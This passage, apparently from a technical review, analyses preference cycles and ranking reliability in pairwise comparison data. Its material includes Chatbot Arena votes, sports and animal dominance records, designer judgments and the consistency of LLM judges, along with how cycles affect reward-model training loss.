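| Edges with a nonzero margin | 162 | 7 |
| Ranking share | 79.8% | 75.8% |
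| Expected share | 26.4% | 67.8% |
| SigRank p-value, uncorrected | 0.000005 | 0.27 |
| Bradley-Terry test of equal scores | Rejects | Rejects |

For LLaMA, none of the 199,999 random flows reached the observed share. The test still detected a ranking when each language had the same total weight, although the share fell to 49%. Differences between languages contribute to the remaining 20% of the original flow, so it isn't necessarily a sign of cycles among the models.

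The Pythia group, which contains only oasst-pythia-12b and dolly-v2-12b, has almost the same ranking share, but random signs would produce a share nearly as large. The Bradley-Terry test rejects equal scores because oasst-pythia-12b won 109 of the 164 votes, which fair coin flips would almost never produce. SigRank finds no ranking because voters in different languages favored different models.

A simpler case shows how both results can be right. Suppose one model wins 63 of 90 votes in English and 3 of 10 in French, so the margins are 0.4 and −0.4. Overall the model wins 66 of 100 votes, and the Bradley-Terry test rejects equal scores with a p-value of about 0.001. The ranking share is (36 − 4)² / (100 × 16) = 64%. This is the lowest share possible with margins of these sizes, because the share would be 100% if both margins had the same sign. It is as high as 64% only because English has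 nine times as many votes.

The Pythia votes are therefore good evidence that people who used the site preferred oasst-pythia-12b overall, but not that they preferred it in every language. When Luo and Liu gave each language equal weight, the ranking share dropped to 7%. They don't conclude that the two models are equal, and seven signs would be too few to show it. Reversing every sign leaves the share unchanged, so seven signs give only 64 distinct cases and a smallest possible p-value of 1/64. The Claude group has five nonzero signs, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/16 and it couldn't have passed the 5% threshold.

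### Correlated votes

The Bradley-Terry test treats every vote as independent. On a public website, one person can vote many times, and a popular prompt can produce repeated votes for the same model. Luo and Liu could not check for either problem because their data do not identify users or prompts. They used simulations to test how much correlation between votes on the same pair of models would matter.

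The simulated data had 18 items, 54 pairs and nine votes per pair. In the null condition, all items were equally good, so a test at the 5% level should have found a ranking in 5% of datasets.

| Correlation between votes on a pair | Bradley-Terry false detections | SigRank false detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 0.10 | 59.0% | About 5% |
| 0.40 | 99.4% | About 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.10 between votes on the same pair made the Bradley-Terry test unreliable. With nine votes per pair, this correlation multiplies the variance of the vote count by 1 + 8 × 0.10 = 1.8, so the nine votes carry about as much information as five independent ones. Margins become larger than chance would produce if votes were independent, and the test counts the excess as differences in score. SigRank avoids this error because it keeps the observed sizes of the margins and tests only their directions.

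This protection makes SigRank less likely to detect real differences. When the votes were independent, the Bradley-Terry test detected a real, moderate difference in 70% of datasets and SigRank in 52%. With a correlation of 0.40, SigRank's detection rate fell to 13%, because the votes contained less information. SigRank protects only against correlation within an edge. If the same people vote on several pairs, the signs of different edges may also be correlated, which would make the p-value unreliable.

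### Testing for cycles

Detecting a ranking doesn't rule out cycles, because a dataset can contain both. Finding the cycles requires a test with the opposite null hypothesis, that scores fit perfectly apart from noise. Singh and Davidov (2026) give such a test in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, which checks whether the residual is larger than noise would make it. Their statistic, R, is the squared size of the cyclic component, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. If scores do fit and the errors are normal with variance σ², R averages σ² times the number of independent cycles. A test of this kind would easily reject the null hypothesis for the LIVE video analyzed earlier, whose cyclic component was about five times what noise alone would produce. That rejection would not establish that viewers had cyclic preferences, because the limit of 1 on each margin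 also adds to the residual.

An analyst can estimate the noise variance from repeated comparisons of the same pair, since these should differ only by noise. With one comparison per pair, the analyst can't separate noise from cycles without outside information about one or the other, but can still use SigRank, which requires only the signs.

The test can't detect anything on a tree, because the residual is always zero there. Singh and Davidov also state that the test works only if the graph contains an inconsistent triangle. This condition is too strict, because a global cycle also makes R large.

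Researchers have traditionally tested for cycles by counting cyclic triangles, as Kendall and Smith proposed in 1940. Singh and Davidov compared the methods on simulated data with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cycles. The triangle count detected the misfit in 8% of datasets, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. Thirty items form 4,060 triangles, so a few real cycles hardly change the count, which also ignores the sizes of the margins. A version that used those sizes detected the misfit in 50% of datasets, and R detected it in 82%.

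R can lose power when some pairs have far more comparisons than others. In another simulation, a single cycle lay among heavily compared pairs, while most other pairs had only two or three comparisons. The test detected the cycle in 11% of datasets when it used every pair, and in 68% when it used only pairs with at least ten comparisons. The test also eventually misses cycles as the number of items grows if the number of cyclic triangles grows more slowly, unless the analyst knows in advance which items to suspect.

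Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine seasons of NBA basketball. In every season, it rejected the model that gives each team one fixed score, with p-values below 0.0002 in eight seasons and 0.045 in the other. But the teams involved in cycles changed from season to season. A team flagged in one season had a 51% chance of being flagged in the next, compared with 39% for other teams. If lasting differences in style caused the cycles, one would expect the same teams to be flagged more consistently. Injuries and trades could also make the model fit poorly, because they change a team's strength during a season.

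### Finding the cycles

A rejection doesn't identify the cycles, and many combinations of triangles can produce the same residual. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2024) look for the smallest combination that explains the one observed. They first test which edges have a nonzero cyclic component. They then add triangles to the model, starting with those whose three edges all tested as nonzero, and stop when the remaining misfit is no larger than expected from noise.

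They tried this on the 2022–23 season of the English Premier League, in which each of the 20 teams played every other team twice. The margin was the difference in expected goals, a measure of the quality of each side's chances. The test rejected the hypothesis that a single score per team explains the margins (p < 0.001), and the method selected three of the 1,140 possible triangles. LASSO, the penalty method used earlier to find bad votes, selected none. Two matches per pair are very few for locating a cycle, so the rejection is better supported than the choice of triangles.

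The estimates also show that a cyclic component doesn't always produce a cycle. In one of the selected triangles, the fitted model puts Aston Villa 0.54 expected goals ahead of Brighton, Brighton 1.86 ahead of West Ham, and West Ham 1.14 ahead of Aston Villa, which is a cycle. Chelsea, Liverpool and Manchester United also form a cycle. The third triangle, made up of Manchester City, Leeds and Leicester, has a cyclic component about as large, but City's score is high enough to keep it ahead of both other teams. The cyclic component only moves Leeds ahead of Leicester, despite Leicester's slightly higher score, so the three teams still have a consistent order. In general, if three items have scores 1 apart, the cyclic flow on each edge must exceed 2 to reverse the result between the top and bottom items.

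Both papers deal with measured margins, such as goal differences. For yes-or-no votes, Singh and Davidov sketch a Bradley-Terry version of their test but consider it unsatisfactory and leave a better one to future work.

### Adding cycles to the Bradley-Terry model

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* deals with votes directly. It sets the log-odds of i beating j to

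s(i) − s(j) + cyclic term for the pair + effect of known attributes of the pair.

A complete graph on ten items has 36 independent cycles, so the cyclic terms could easily fit noise. The model limits this with a horseshoe prior, which pulls most of them close to zero but lets a few stay large if the data strongly support them. The fitting procedure draws thousands of plausible sets of parameters. The share of draws without a cycle is the estimated probability that an overall order exists.

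Ignoring real cycles makes the usual error estimates far too small. In simulations with ten items, 20 votes per pair and strong cycles, the 95% intervals from an ordinary Bayesian Bradley-Terry model contained the true log-odds only 36% of the time. Adding a cyclic term to the model raised coverage to 93%. The simulated data followed the formula of the model with the cyclic term, which favors that model.

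The paper's main example is a record of 10,693 fights among ten canaries in 1936 and 1937. On the log-odds scale, the ranking component made up 57% of the flow and the cyclic component 43%. Every draw contained a cycle, so the birds had no overall order. The observer noticed at the time that males usually dominated females, but a female tended to dominate her own mate in the breeding season. This can create a cycle, and one appeared in the model's results, in which a female dominated her mate, who dominated another male, who dominated her.

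Sex and mating explained 82% of the ranking component but only 34% of the cyclic component. The rest of the cyclic component may partly reflect change over time, because the model combines fights from ten months and can't represent a relationship that reversed during the breeding season.

The canary data are unusually rich, with about 240 fights per pair. A second dataset, on nine guanacos (relatives of the llama), has 503 interactions, or about 14 per pair. For the guanacos, the model gave an inconclusive 63% probability that an overall order exists. It ranked the only male last with some confidence, but the finer distinctions among the females depended on the choice of prior. Estimates for pairs that never met are extrapolations, so the probability of an order also depends on the prior when the graph is sparse.

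### When a few votes decide the winner

Even when a test clearly detects a ranking, the top place can depend on very few votes. SigRank detected a ranking in the English votes from Chatbot Arena, but Luo and Liu changed the Bradley-Terry winner from gpt-4 to claude-instant-v1 by removing 139 of the 20,670 votes (0.7%). Both results can hold because the ranking covers 20 models, many of them far apart, and the winner depends only on the gap between the top two.

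Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found a more extreme case in another set of Chatbot Arena votes. Removing two of the 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

Testing every set of votes would take too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two chatbots. It removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, refits the ranking model exactly, and checks whether the order has changed. The exact refit ensures that every reported change is real, but the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the order.

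Both removed votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect in the Bradley-Terry model because a vote's pull on a score is roughly the result minus the predicted probability of winning. For a model with a 90% chance of winning, a win pulls the score up by 0.1 and a loss pulls it down by 0.9, so one loss cancels about nine wins. An AI judge rated the two votes as atypical of what users would prefer, but that doesn't make them mistakes, and deleting them for this reason would raise the same problem as deleting dissenting raters.

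Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other websites where people vote on AI models, on votes by AI judges, and on sports results.

| Data | Judge | Removals that change the top place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
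| Webdev Arena (web design) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was the most stable of the AI rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is probably because it uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters. It also compares only six models, so the top two may be further apart. The basketball result shows that this sensitivity isn't limited to chatbots or matters of taste.

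These figures describe the worst case. Losing two votes at random from 57,477 would almost never change the winner, and the result for Chatbot Arena mainly shows that two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied. Chatbot Arena publishes a ranking based on confidence intervals, which allows for ties. But Huang and colleagues found that removing a small fraction of votes could sometimes change that ranking too, so that a model no longer held first place alone.

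## Counting cycles in designers' rankings and long-form answer preferences

The simplest way to look for cycles is to count how many triples of items form a loop, using every triple for which all three pairs have an answer. This requires no scores. Several studies from 2026 use this count on human raters or on AI judges, which are language models that pick the better of two texts or images. As with the sign-flip test for Chatbot Arena votes, the result means little without the rate that chance would produce.

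### Chance rates

As noted earlier, a judge who answers at random produces a cycle in 25% of triples. The rate is much lower for majorities of raters who each submit a ranking. Suppose three raters each pick one of the six rankings of A, B and C at random. Of the 216 combinations, only 12 produce a majority cycle, or 5.6%. With five raters the figure is 540 of 7,776, or 6.9%. The rate is low because each ranking is itself consistent. Someone who puts A above B and B above C cannot put C above A, so votes for the three legs of a loop tend to offset one another. The correlation between any two legs is −1/3. With very many raters the margins approach a normal distribution with this correlation, and the chance of a cycle approaches

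1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

Social choice theorists call the assumption that rankings are random the "impartial culture", and works such as *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) use it to calculate how often majority voting fails to produce a winner.

With more items there are more triples, so the chance of finding at least one cycle rises.

| Source of the answers | Cyclic triples | Sets of four items with a cycle |
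|---|---|---|
| One person's ranking | 0% | 0% |
| Majorities of five random rankings | 6.9% | 21.1% |
| Independent coin flips | 25% | 62.5% |

If every pair has a winner, one can count the cyclic triples without inspecting each of them. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula that goes back to Kendall and Smith. If item i wins s(i) of its comparisons,

cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(i) · (s(i) − 1)/2.

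The first term is the number of triples. In a consistent triple, exactly one item beats the other two, so the second term is the number of consistent triples. Four items with 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins have 4 − 2 = 2 cyclic triples, the maximum for four items.

Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is one minus the number of cyclic triples divided by its maximum. If every choice is a coin flip, the coefficient averages 0.5 with four items, 0.3 with eight and 0.09 with thirty, so it also has to be compared with chance. A value near 1 does not mean that curl is negligible, although Pokharel and colleagues treat it that way. As shown earlier, a unanimous ranking has no cyclic triples, and therefore a coefficient of 1, but can still have up to a third of its flow in the cyclic component.

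### Five designers and four designs

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to judge posters, logos, flyers and similar images from four AI image generators. One group of five judged aesthetic qualities, and another five judged how well the images matched the prompt. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. The designers chose between two images at a time, and the researchers turned each designer's choices into a ranking of the four images.

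The table shows three measures for each criterion. Agreement is the average Kendall's tau between two designers. The average majority is the average share of the five designers who preferred the winning item in a pair.

| Criterion | Agreement | Average majority | Prompts with a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics: overall | 0.159 | 74.4% | 15.0% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 73.7% | 12.5% |
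| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 73.4% | 8.7% |
| Color harmony | 0.103 | 72.3% | 13.8% |
| Typography (craft) | 0.119 | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| Description: overall | 0.163 | 74.5% | 15.0% |
| Color accuracy | 0.144 | 74.1% | 11.3% |
| Spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 75.0% | 15.0% |
| Typography (correct text) | 0.224 | 76.7% | 6.2% |
| Random rankings | 0 | 68.8% | 21.1% |

The designers agreed slightly more than random raters would on every criterion. A tau of 0.15 means that two designers put about 58% of pairs in the same order. Across all criteria, the designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs and split three to two on 47%, compared with 6% and 63% for random rankings. Zhu and colleagues give 62.5% as the average majority expected from random rankings, but this is the chance of a three-to-two split. The correct average is 68.75%, so the designers were closer to random on this measure than the paper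 suggests.

All nine cycle rates are below the 21.1% expected from random rankings. With 80 prompts each, only four are significantly lower on their own: visual hierarchy, color accuracy and both kinds of typography. The evidence is much stronger when all 720 prompts are combined, since cycles appeared in 84 of them (11.7%) and random rankings would produce about 152.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew samples of five raters and four items from other datasets. Sushi rankings had an agreement of 0.14 and cycles in 10.7% of samples. Film ratings had more agreement, 0.22, but also more cycles, 14.6%. Choices between AI-generated photos had the most agreement, 0.30, and the fewest cycles, 6.0%. The cycle rate therefore does not always fall as agreement rises.

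### Whether factions raise the cycle rate

Zhu and colleagues use the cycle rate to choose between two explanations of the designers' disagreement. Cycles should be rarer than among random raters if the designers share a weak common order and each adds some noise, but more common if they belong to factions with consistent but unrelated tastes. No criterion had a cycle rate above the random rate, so Zhu and colleagues rule out factions and recommend a single aggregate reward model over a mixture of models.

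The prediction about factions is wrong in the most obvious case, where five designers form two factions and everyone in a faction has the same ranking. One faction has at least three members, so the majority agrees with its ranking in every pair. The cycle rate is therefore zero, however opposed the factions are.

Three factions need not raise the rate either. Suppose five raters split into factions of two, two and one, and each faction shares a random ranking independent of the others. Any two factions can outvote the third, so the result is the same as for three independent raters. About 5.6% of triples are cyclic, compared with 6.9% for five independent raters.

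Factions do raise the rate of cycles if their rankings rotate, as in Condorcet's example. If each of five raters holds A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B with equal probability, a cycle forms whenever no ranking has more than two supporters, which happens in 90 of 243 cases, or 37%. In a very large group, a cycle would almost always form.

Voting theory supports this distinction. In *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman treat random rankings as the most likely to produce majority cycles, except for populations whose majorities already form a cycle. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) shows that in large groups, the chance of a cycle falls exponentially as voters are added if no mixture of the preferences people might hold produces a majority cycle or a loop that includes ties. Otherwise, cycles can persist in groups of any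 size.

The low rates in TASTE therefore rule out random raters and make rotating factions unlikely, but two noisy camps of designers could produce them just as well as a shared order could. Agreement between individual designers is better evidence. In the aesthetics group, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria. In the other group, it included the same designer on three of the four. This looks more like a single dissenter in each group than two camps, though five people are too few to tell us much about factions among designers in general.

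### Answers that cannot form a cycle

The cycles in TASTE all come from disagreements between designers. Zhu and colleagues found no intransitive triple within any one designer's answers, but this is weak evidence that the designers were consistent. Nine criteria, 80 prompts, five designers and four triples per prompt give 14,400 triples. If the designers had made a mistake on only one choice in a hundred, about 140 of these triples would be cyclic.

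The zero more likely comes from how the researchers collected or processed the answers. Designers kept choosing "until their ranking was settled", and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each designer's choices and kept the resulting order. Suppose a designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. A, B and C then have two wins each, so the model gives them equal scores. Turning these scores into a strict ranking requires an arbitrary tiebreak and removes the cycle.

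A much larger dataset has a similar limit. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) draws on three existing collections for its 1.3 million preferences between long answers to about 300,000 questions. In two of the collections, people compared pairs of answers, but these hold only about 53,000 records. The other 96% or so must come from SHP-2, a collection of comments from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

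SHP-2 labels comment A as preferred to comment B if A appeared later but had a higher score, without anyone comparing the two directly. The timing rule is there because a later comment has had less time to collect votes. A cycle would require every comment in the loop to have a higher score than the next one, which is impossible, so the inferred preferences would contain no cycles whatever the readers thought.

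Jahan and colleagues give no cycle rate for people's preferences. They mention only that human annotations may be noisy, since even experts sometimes disagree about the best answer. They report agreement scores of 0.65 and 0.55 among five annotators, but these are for judging whether a prompt counts as a long-form question, not which answer is better.

### Triples that cannot be tested

The cycle rates in *LFQA-HP-1M* are for AI judges. Jahan and colleagues found violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers class some triples as "not testable". In their example, a judge prefers B to both A and C. B comes first however the judge ranks A and C, so comparing A with C cannot complete a cycle. The same is true if B loses both comparisons. Comparing A with C can complete a cycle only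 if the first two preferences form a chain, such as A over B and B over C.

Untestable triples are always consistent, so leaving them out raises the cycle rate. If choices are random, the first two comparisons in a triple form a chain (such as A over B and B over C) half the time, and the third turns half of these chains into cycles. Random choices therefore produce cycles in 25% of all triples but 50% of testable ones. Jahan and colleagues do not state which denominator they used or how many triples they tested.

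The difference is large for real judges too. A consistent triple is testable only if the first two questions both include its middle item, which happens a third of the time if the questions come in arbitrary order. A cycle rate of x among testable triples then corresponds to a rate of x/(3 − 2x) among all triples. If the published rates exclude untestable triples, they correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

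These converted rates would be close to those in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), in which four AI judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge. Gupta and Kumar warn that these averages hide widespread inconsistency, because 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle, and up to 67% did when the judges assessed fluency.

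Much of this contrast arises because each document has eight summaries, which form 56 triples. Even a rate of 0.8% therefore means nearly one cycle for every two documents. Coin flips would produce a cycle in more than 99.9% of documents. The uneven spread of cycles across documents is more informative. On one document, 17 of the 56 triples from the judge Mistral-Small were cyclic, more than the average of 14 for coin flips and close to the maximum of 20. This judge's ranking of those eight summaries would be worthless, even though its average rate was only 4.1%.

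A low cycle rate does not prove that a judge has stable preferences. A judge that shuffled the items at random and answered every question according to that order would never produce a cycle, but its ranking would change with each run. Pokharel and colleagues found a milder mismatch between cycle rates and stability when three language models ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets and Qwen had the most on three of them, yet Qwen's rankings changed least between runs on all four.

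### Presentation order and ties

A judge who has no preferences and always picks the first item shown can produce either a cycle or a consistent ranking, depending on the order within each pair. Asked "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A", the judge picks A, B and C, which forms a cycle. Changing the last question to "A or C" produces the ranking A, B, C. If the order within each pair is random, a quarter of triples are cyclic on average. If the researcher asks about each pair in both orders and counts a changed answer as a tie, there are no cycles.

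Real judges can come close to this. Zhu and colleagues tested six AI judges on the TASTE images, and the judges picked the same side in both orders for 44% to 87% of pairs. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior in 24% to 53% of pairs when four judges compared summaries of similar length (*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*). These judges usually favored the summary next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article from before the summaries to after them often reversed the bias.

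Zarei and colleagues then looked for cycles only in triples where the judge had picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Each judge saw 800 triples with the article first and 800 with the article last. Of the 6,400 triples, 2,032 passed this filter, and 13 of those were cyclic. The filter removes answers that depend on position, but it also removes most close calls, where cycles are most likely, so the resulting rate describes only the judges' firm preferences.

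Another approach keeps close calls as ties. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six AI judges compare school reading texts by difficulty and student essays by quality, and counted a pair as tied if a judge's answer changed when the order of the two texts was swapped. They found no full cycles. In up to 4.9% of triples, the judge preferred A to B and B to C but tied A with C. In another 3.6% to 29.3%, the judge tied A with B and B with C but did not tie A with C.

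This last pattern is compatible with consistent preferences. If a judge can detect only score gaps above 0.5, and A, B and C have scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the judge ties both neighboring pairs and still prefers A to C. If the judge is forced to choose and breaks the two ties at random, B beats A and C beats B a quarter of the time, which creates a cycle. For Gemma-3-4B, the judge with the most such triples, random tie-breaking alone would make about 7% of all triples cyclic.

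The table compares the published rates for AI judges.

| Study | Cyclic triples | Triples counted |
|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% to 15.3% | Possibly only testable ones |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence) | 0.8% to 4.1% | All |
| Zarei and colleagues | 0% to 1.7% | Only those with the same winners in both orders |
| Brocai and Becker | 0% | All, with changed answers as ties |

The differences between studies may come as much from the counting rules as from the judges. Cycles among closely matched items also do little harm to a ranking. When the order of the two reading texts in a pair was switched, Gemma-3-4B kept its answer for only 22% of pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano kept its answer for 78%. Yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69.

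Judges who are allowed to declare a tie may still rarely do so. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested judges on pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well but differed in style. Judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases when they saw both responses together, but gave equal scores in 85% to 93% when they scored each response separately.

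The option can even make answers less stable. When Zarei and colleagues added it to the ordinary prompt, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings, partly because judges called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. The option worked better when judges first analyzed the summaries in writing on each criterion. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either. But the judges then picked a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, which leaves few complete triples that could contain a cycle.

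Presentation order and wording do not explain all the inconsistency. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to choose repeatedly between every pair of 50 items, using four wordings and both presentation orders. The items were jokes, cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people whom a runaway car might hit. Chawla and colleagues tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Every model violated this condition more than noise around a single ranking would explain, even with wording and presentation order held fixed.

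Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models switch between several consistent orders, which would produce cycles in the same way as a group of voters. These cycles do not necessarily mean that the models hold several sets of values, because mistaken beliefs can produce the same pattern. Some models also seemed to use several orders for city populations, where only one order is correct.

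None of these studies shows whether people or AI judges are more consistent. The 11.7% in TASTE is the share of prompts on which the majority preferences of five people formed a cycle, while the AI rates mostly describe triples that one model judged alone. Chawla and colleagues include human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, but they pool answers from many people, so cycles could come from disagreement among them. A fair comparison would require asking each person and each model about every pair separately, in both orders, and keeping the individual answers.

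## What a single reward score cannot fit

The number of cycles doesn't show how much they affect a reward model. A cycle of 51% majorities counts the same as a cycle of 90% majorities but hardly affects the model's predictions. Dong and colleagues measure the effect as an increase in training loss. They measure the loss from forcing pooled preferences onto one scale separately from the loss caused by the model's failure to tell some responses apart.

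### Two parts of the excess loss

Even a perfect model has a positive loss when raters give different answers. If two thirds of them choose A over B, the best possible prediction is 2/3, and the average loss is 0.637 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) If the true share is p and the model predicts q, the loss rises by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

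KL(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero only when q equals p. The average of this increase over all comparisons is the excess loss.

A reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes a score from that list. Two responses to a prompt with the same representation must get the same score. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the model. Dong and colleagues prove that

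excess loss = average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, q).

The first term is the embedding loss, the information lost when the representation merges responses that raters treat differently. The second is the agreement cost, the gap between the merged preferences and the closest predictions the model's scores can produce. The split is exact because the model makes the same prediction q for all pairs with the same representation, so only the average of p over those pairs affects the second term.

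### The price of a cycle

Dong and colleagues illustrate the two terms with the Condorcet cycle from the first section, in which each majority is two thirds. Equal scores fit this cycle best because any change in the scores raises some gaps around the loop and lowers others by the same total, so the first-order effects on the loss cancel, and the loss curves upward in every direction. With equal scores, the model predicts 1/2 for each pair, and the excess loss is 0.693 − 0.637, or about 0.057 nats per comparison.

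The 0.057 is all agreement cost if the representation separates all three responses. If it merges A and C, the cycle disappears, as shown earlier, and the same 0.057 becomes embedding loss.

For larger datasets, Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound from cycle sums. Let S be the sum of the log-odds around a triangle, which is 3 log 2 = 2.08 in the example. Fitted score gaps sum to zero, so the errors on the three edges have to add up to S, and their squares are smallest when each error is S/3. An error of size a costs at least κa²/2, where κ is the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among the three pairs. The average cost per comparison is therefore at least κS²/18. With κ = 2/9, this comes to 0.053 nats, close to the true 0.057. The general theorem averages over triples of responses drawn at random:

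agreement cost ≥ (1/18) · average of κS².

The draws are independent, so some triples contain the same response twice. These triples contribute nothing to the bound, which makes it weaker when there are few responses. The theorem also applies only to models whose predictions are never more lopsided than the merged preferences.

An error of size a in the log-odds also adds at most a²/8 to the expected log loss, because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. The HodgeRank scores for the example leave an error of log 2 on each edge, so they add at most 0.060. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that this bound becomes accurate when all the preferences are weak. The added log loss is then about one eighth of the mean square of the cyclic component, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons.

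Xing applied this to the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes in which removing two votes had changed the winner. After excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the log-odds flow. In votes simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, sampling error alone produced 2.5% on average and reached 4.2% or more in about one simulation in 120. The excess therefore probably reflects real cycles or some other departure from the Bradley-Terry model.

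The cycles are also very small. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 that the approximation predicts, and about 0.0013 bits remained after Xing subtracted the expected contribution of sampling error. The loss for the 2/3 cycle is 0.082 bits, about sixty times that remainder. Letting the model represent cycles would hardly improve its predictions for a typical vote. This result concerns whole chatbots, though, and averaging over prompts could hide larger cycles among responses to a single prompt.

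### Finer representations

A finer representation can expose cycles because merging responses averages their preferences. In the coarsest representation, all responses look the same, so every merged preference is 1/2 and there are no cycles. If the three majorities in a true cycle each exceed 1/2 by at least 0.2, and merging shifts none of them by more than 0.1, the cycle survives with majorities at least 0.1 above 1/2. As the representation becomes finer, these shifts get smaller on average, so more cycles are certain to survive. Dong and colleagues prove only that this guaranteed minimum rises, and the actual agreement cost can still fall at some steps.

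The researchers tested the theory on three sets of human preferences. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes on a continuous scale, which the researchers turned into pairwise preferences by comparing ratings. Sushi contains people's rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers in conversations. The researchers computed representations with the pretrained text encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for all three datasets, and also with all-mpnet-base-v2 for Jester and Sushi. They grouped items with the same representation and fitted one score per group.

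In all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and Dong and colleagues conclude that richer representations can make a reward model fit worse.

The experiments don't support that conclusion. If the finer representation contains everything in the coarser one, as the theory assumes, a model can ignore the extra detail and reproduce the coarser model's scores. The lowest achievable loss on the same data therefore never rises with the dimension. Where the measured total did rise, either the representation broke the assumption or the fitting procedure, gradient descent, caused the rise, perhaps by stopping short of the optimum. A finer representation can also do worse on new data by fitting noise, but these experiments measured the loss on the full datasets.

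Dong and colleagues do not report how much of the loss on real data came from cycles. The agreement cost would overstate that share, because it includes every departure from the Bradley-Terry model, including sampling error. The MT-Bench data are especially sparse, with 3,355 human votes on six chatbots' answers to 80 questions, an average of fewer than three votes per pair of answers. In Jester and Sushi, as in the Netflix ratings, any cycles must come from combining different people's preferences.

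The same split applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The chatbot's own probabilities imply a score for each response. But one constant in the DPO result is wrong. For reward models, Dong and colleagues show that the embedding loss is at least twice the average squared difference between p and p̃. In the three-response example with A and C merged, this lower bound is 0.056, just below the true loss of 0.057. The DPO version uses eight times the average squared difference, which would give 0.22, well above the true loss.

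Dong and colleagues also considered repeated training, in which the chatbot shifts towards high-scoring responses and the reward model is then fitted to the new mix. This process does not necessarily shrink either term, and the total excess loss grew over ten rounds on synthetic data. The process can settle only when all the responses that the chatbot still produces have equal scores, for example when it always gives the same answer.

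### When cycles become almost certain

A model that distinguishes more responses has more triples in which a cycle could appear. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle among n responses is at least

1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but the number that grows is the number of responses. The number of raters stays fixed and can be as low as three.

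Every rater has a strict ranking of all n responses. In the first version of the theorem, each rater draws a ranking at random, with all orders equally likely. The second version uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A rater picks a first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. All raters use the same weights, which must stay between two fixed limits as n grows.

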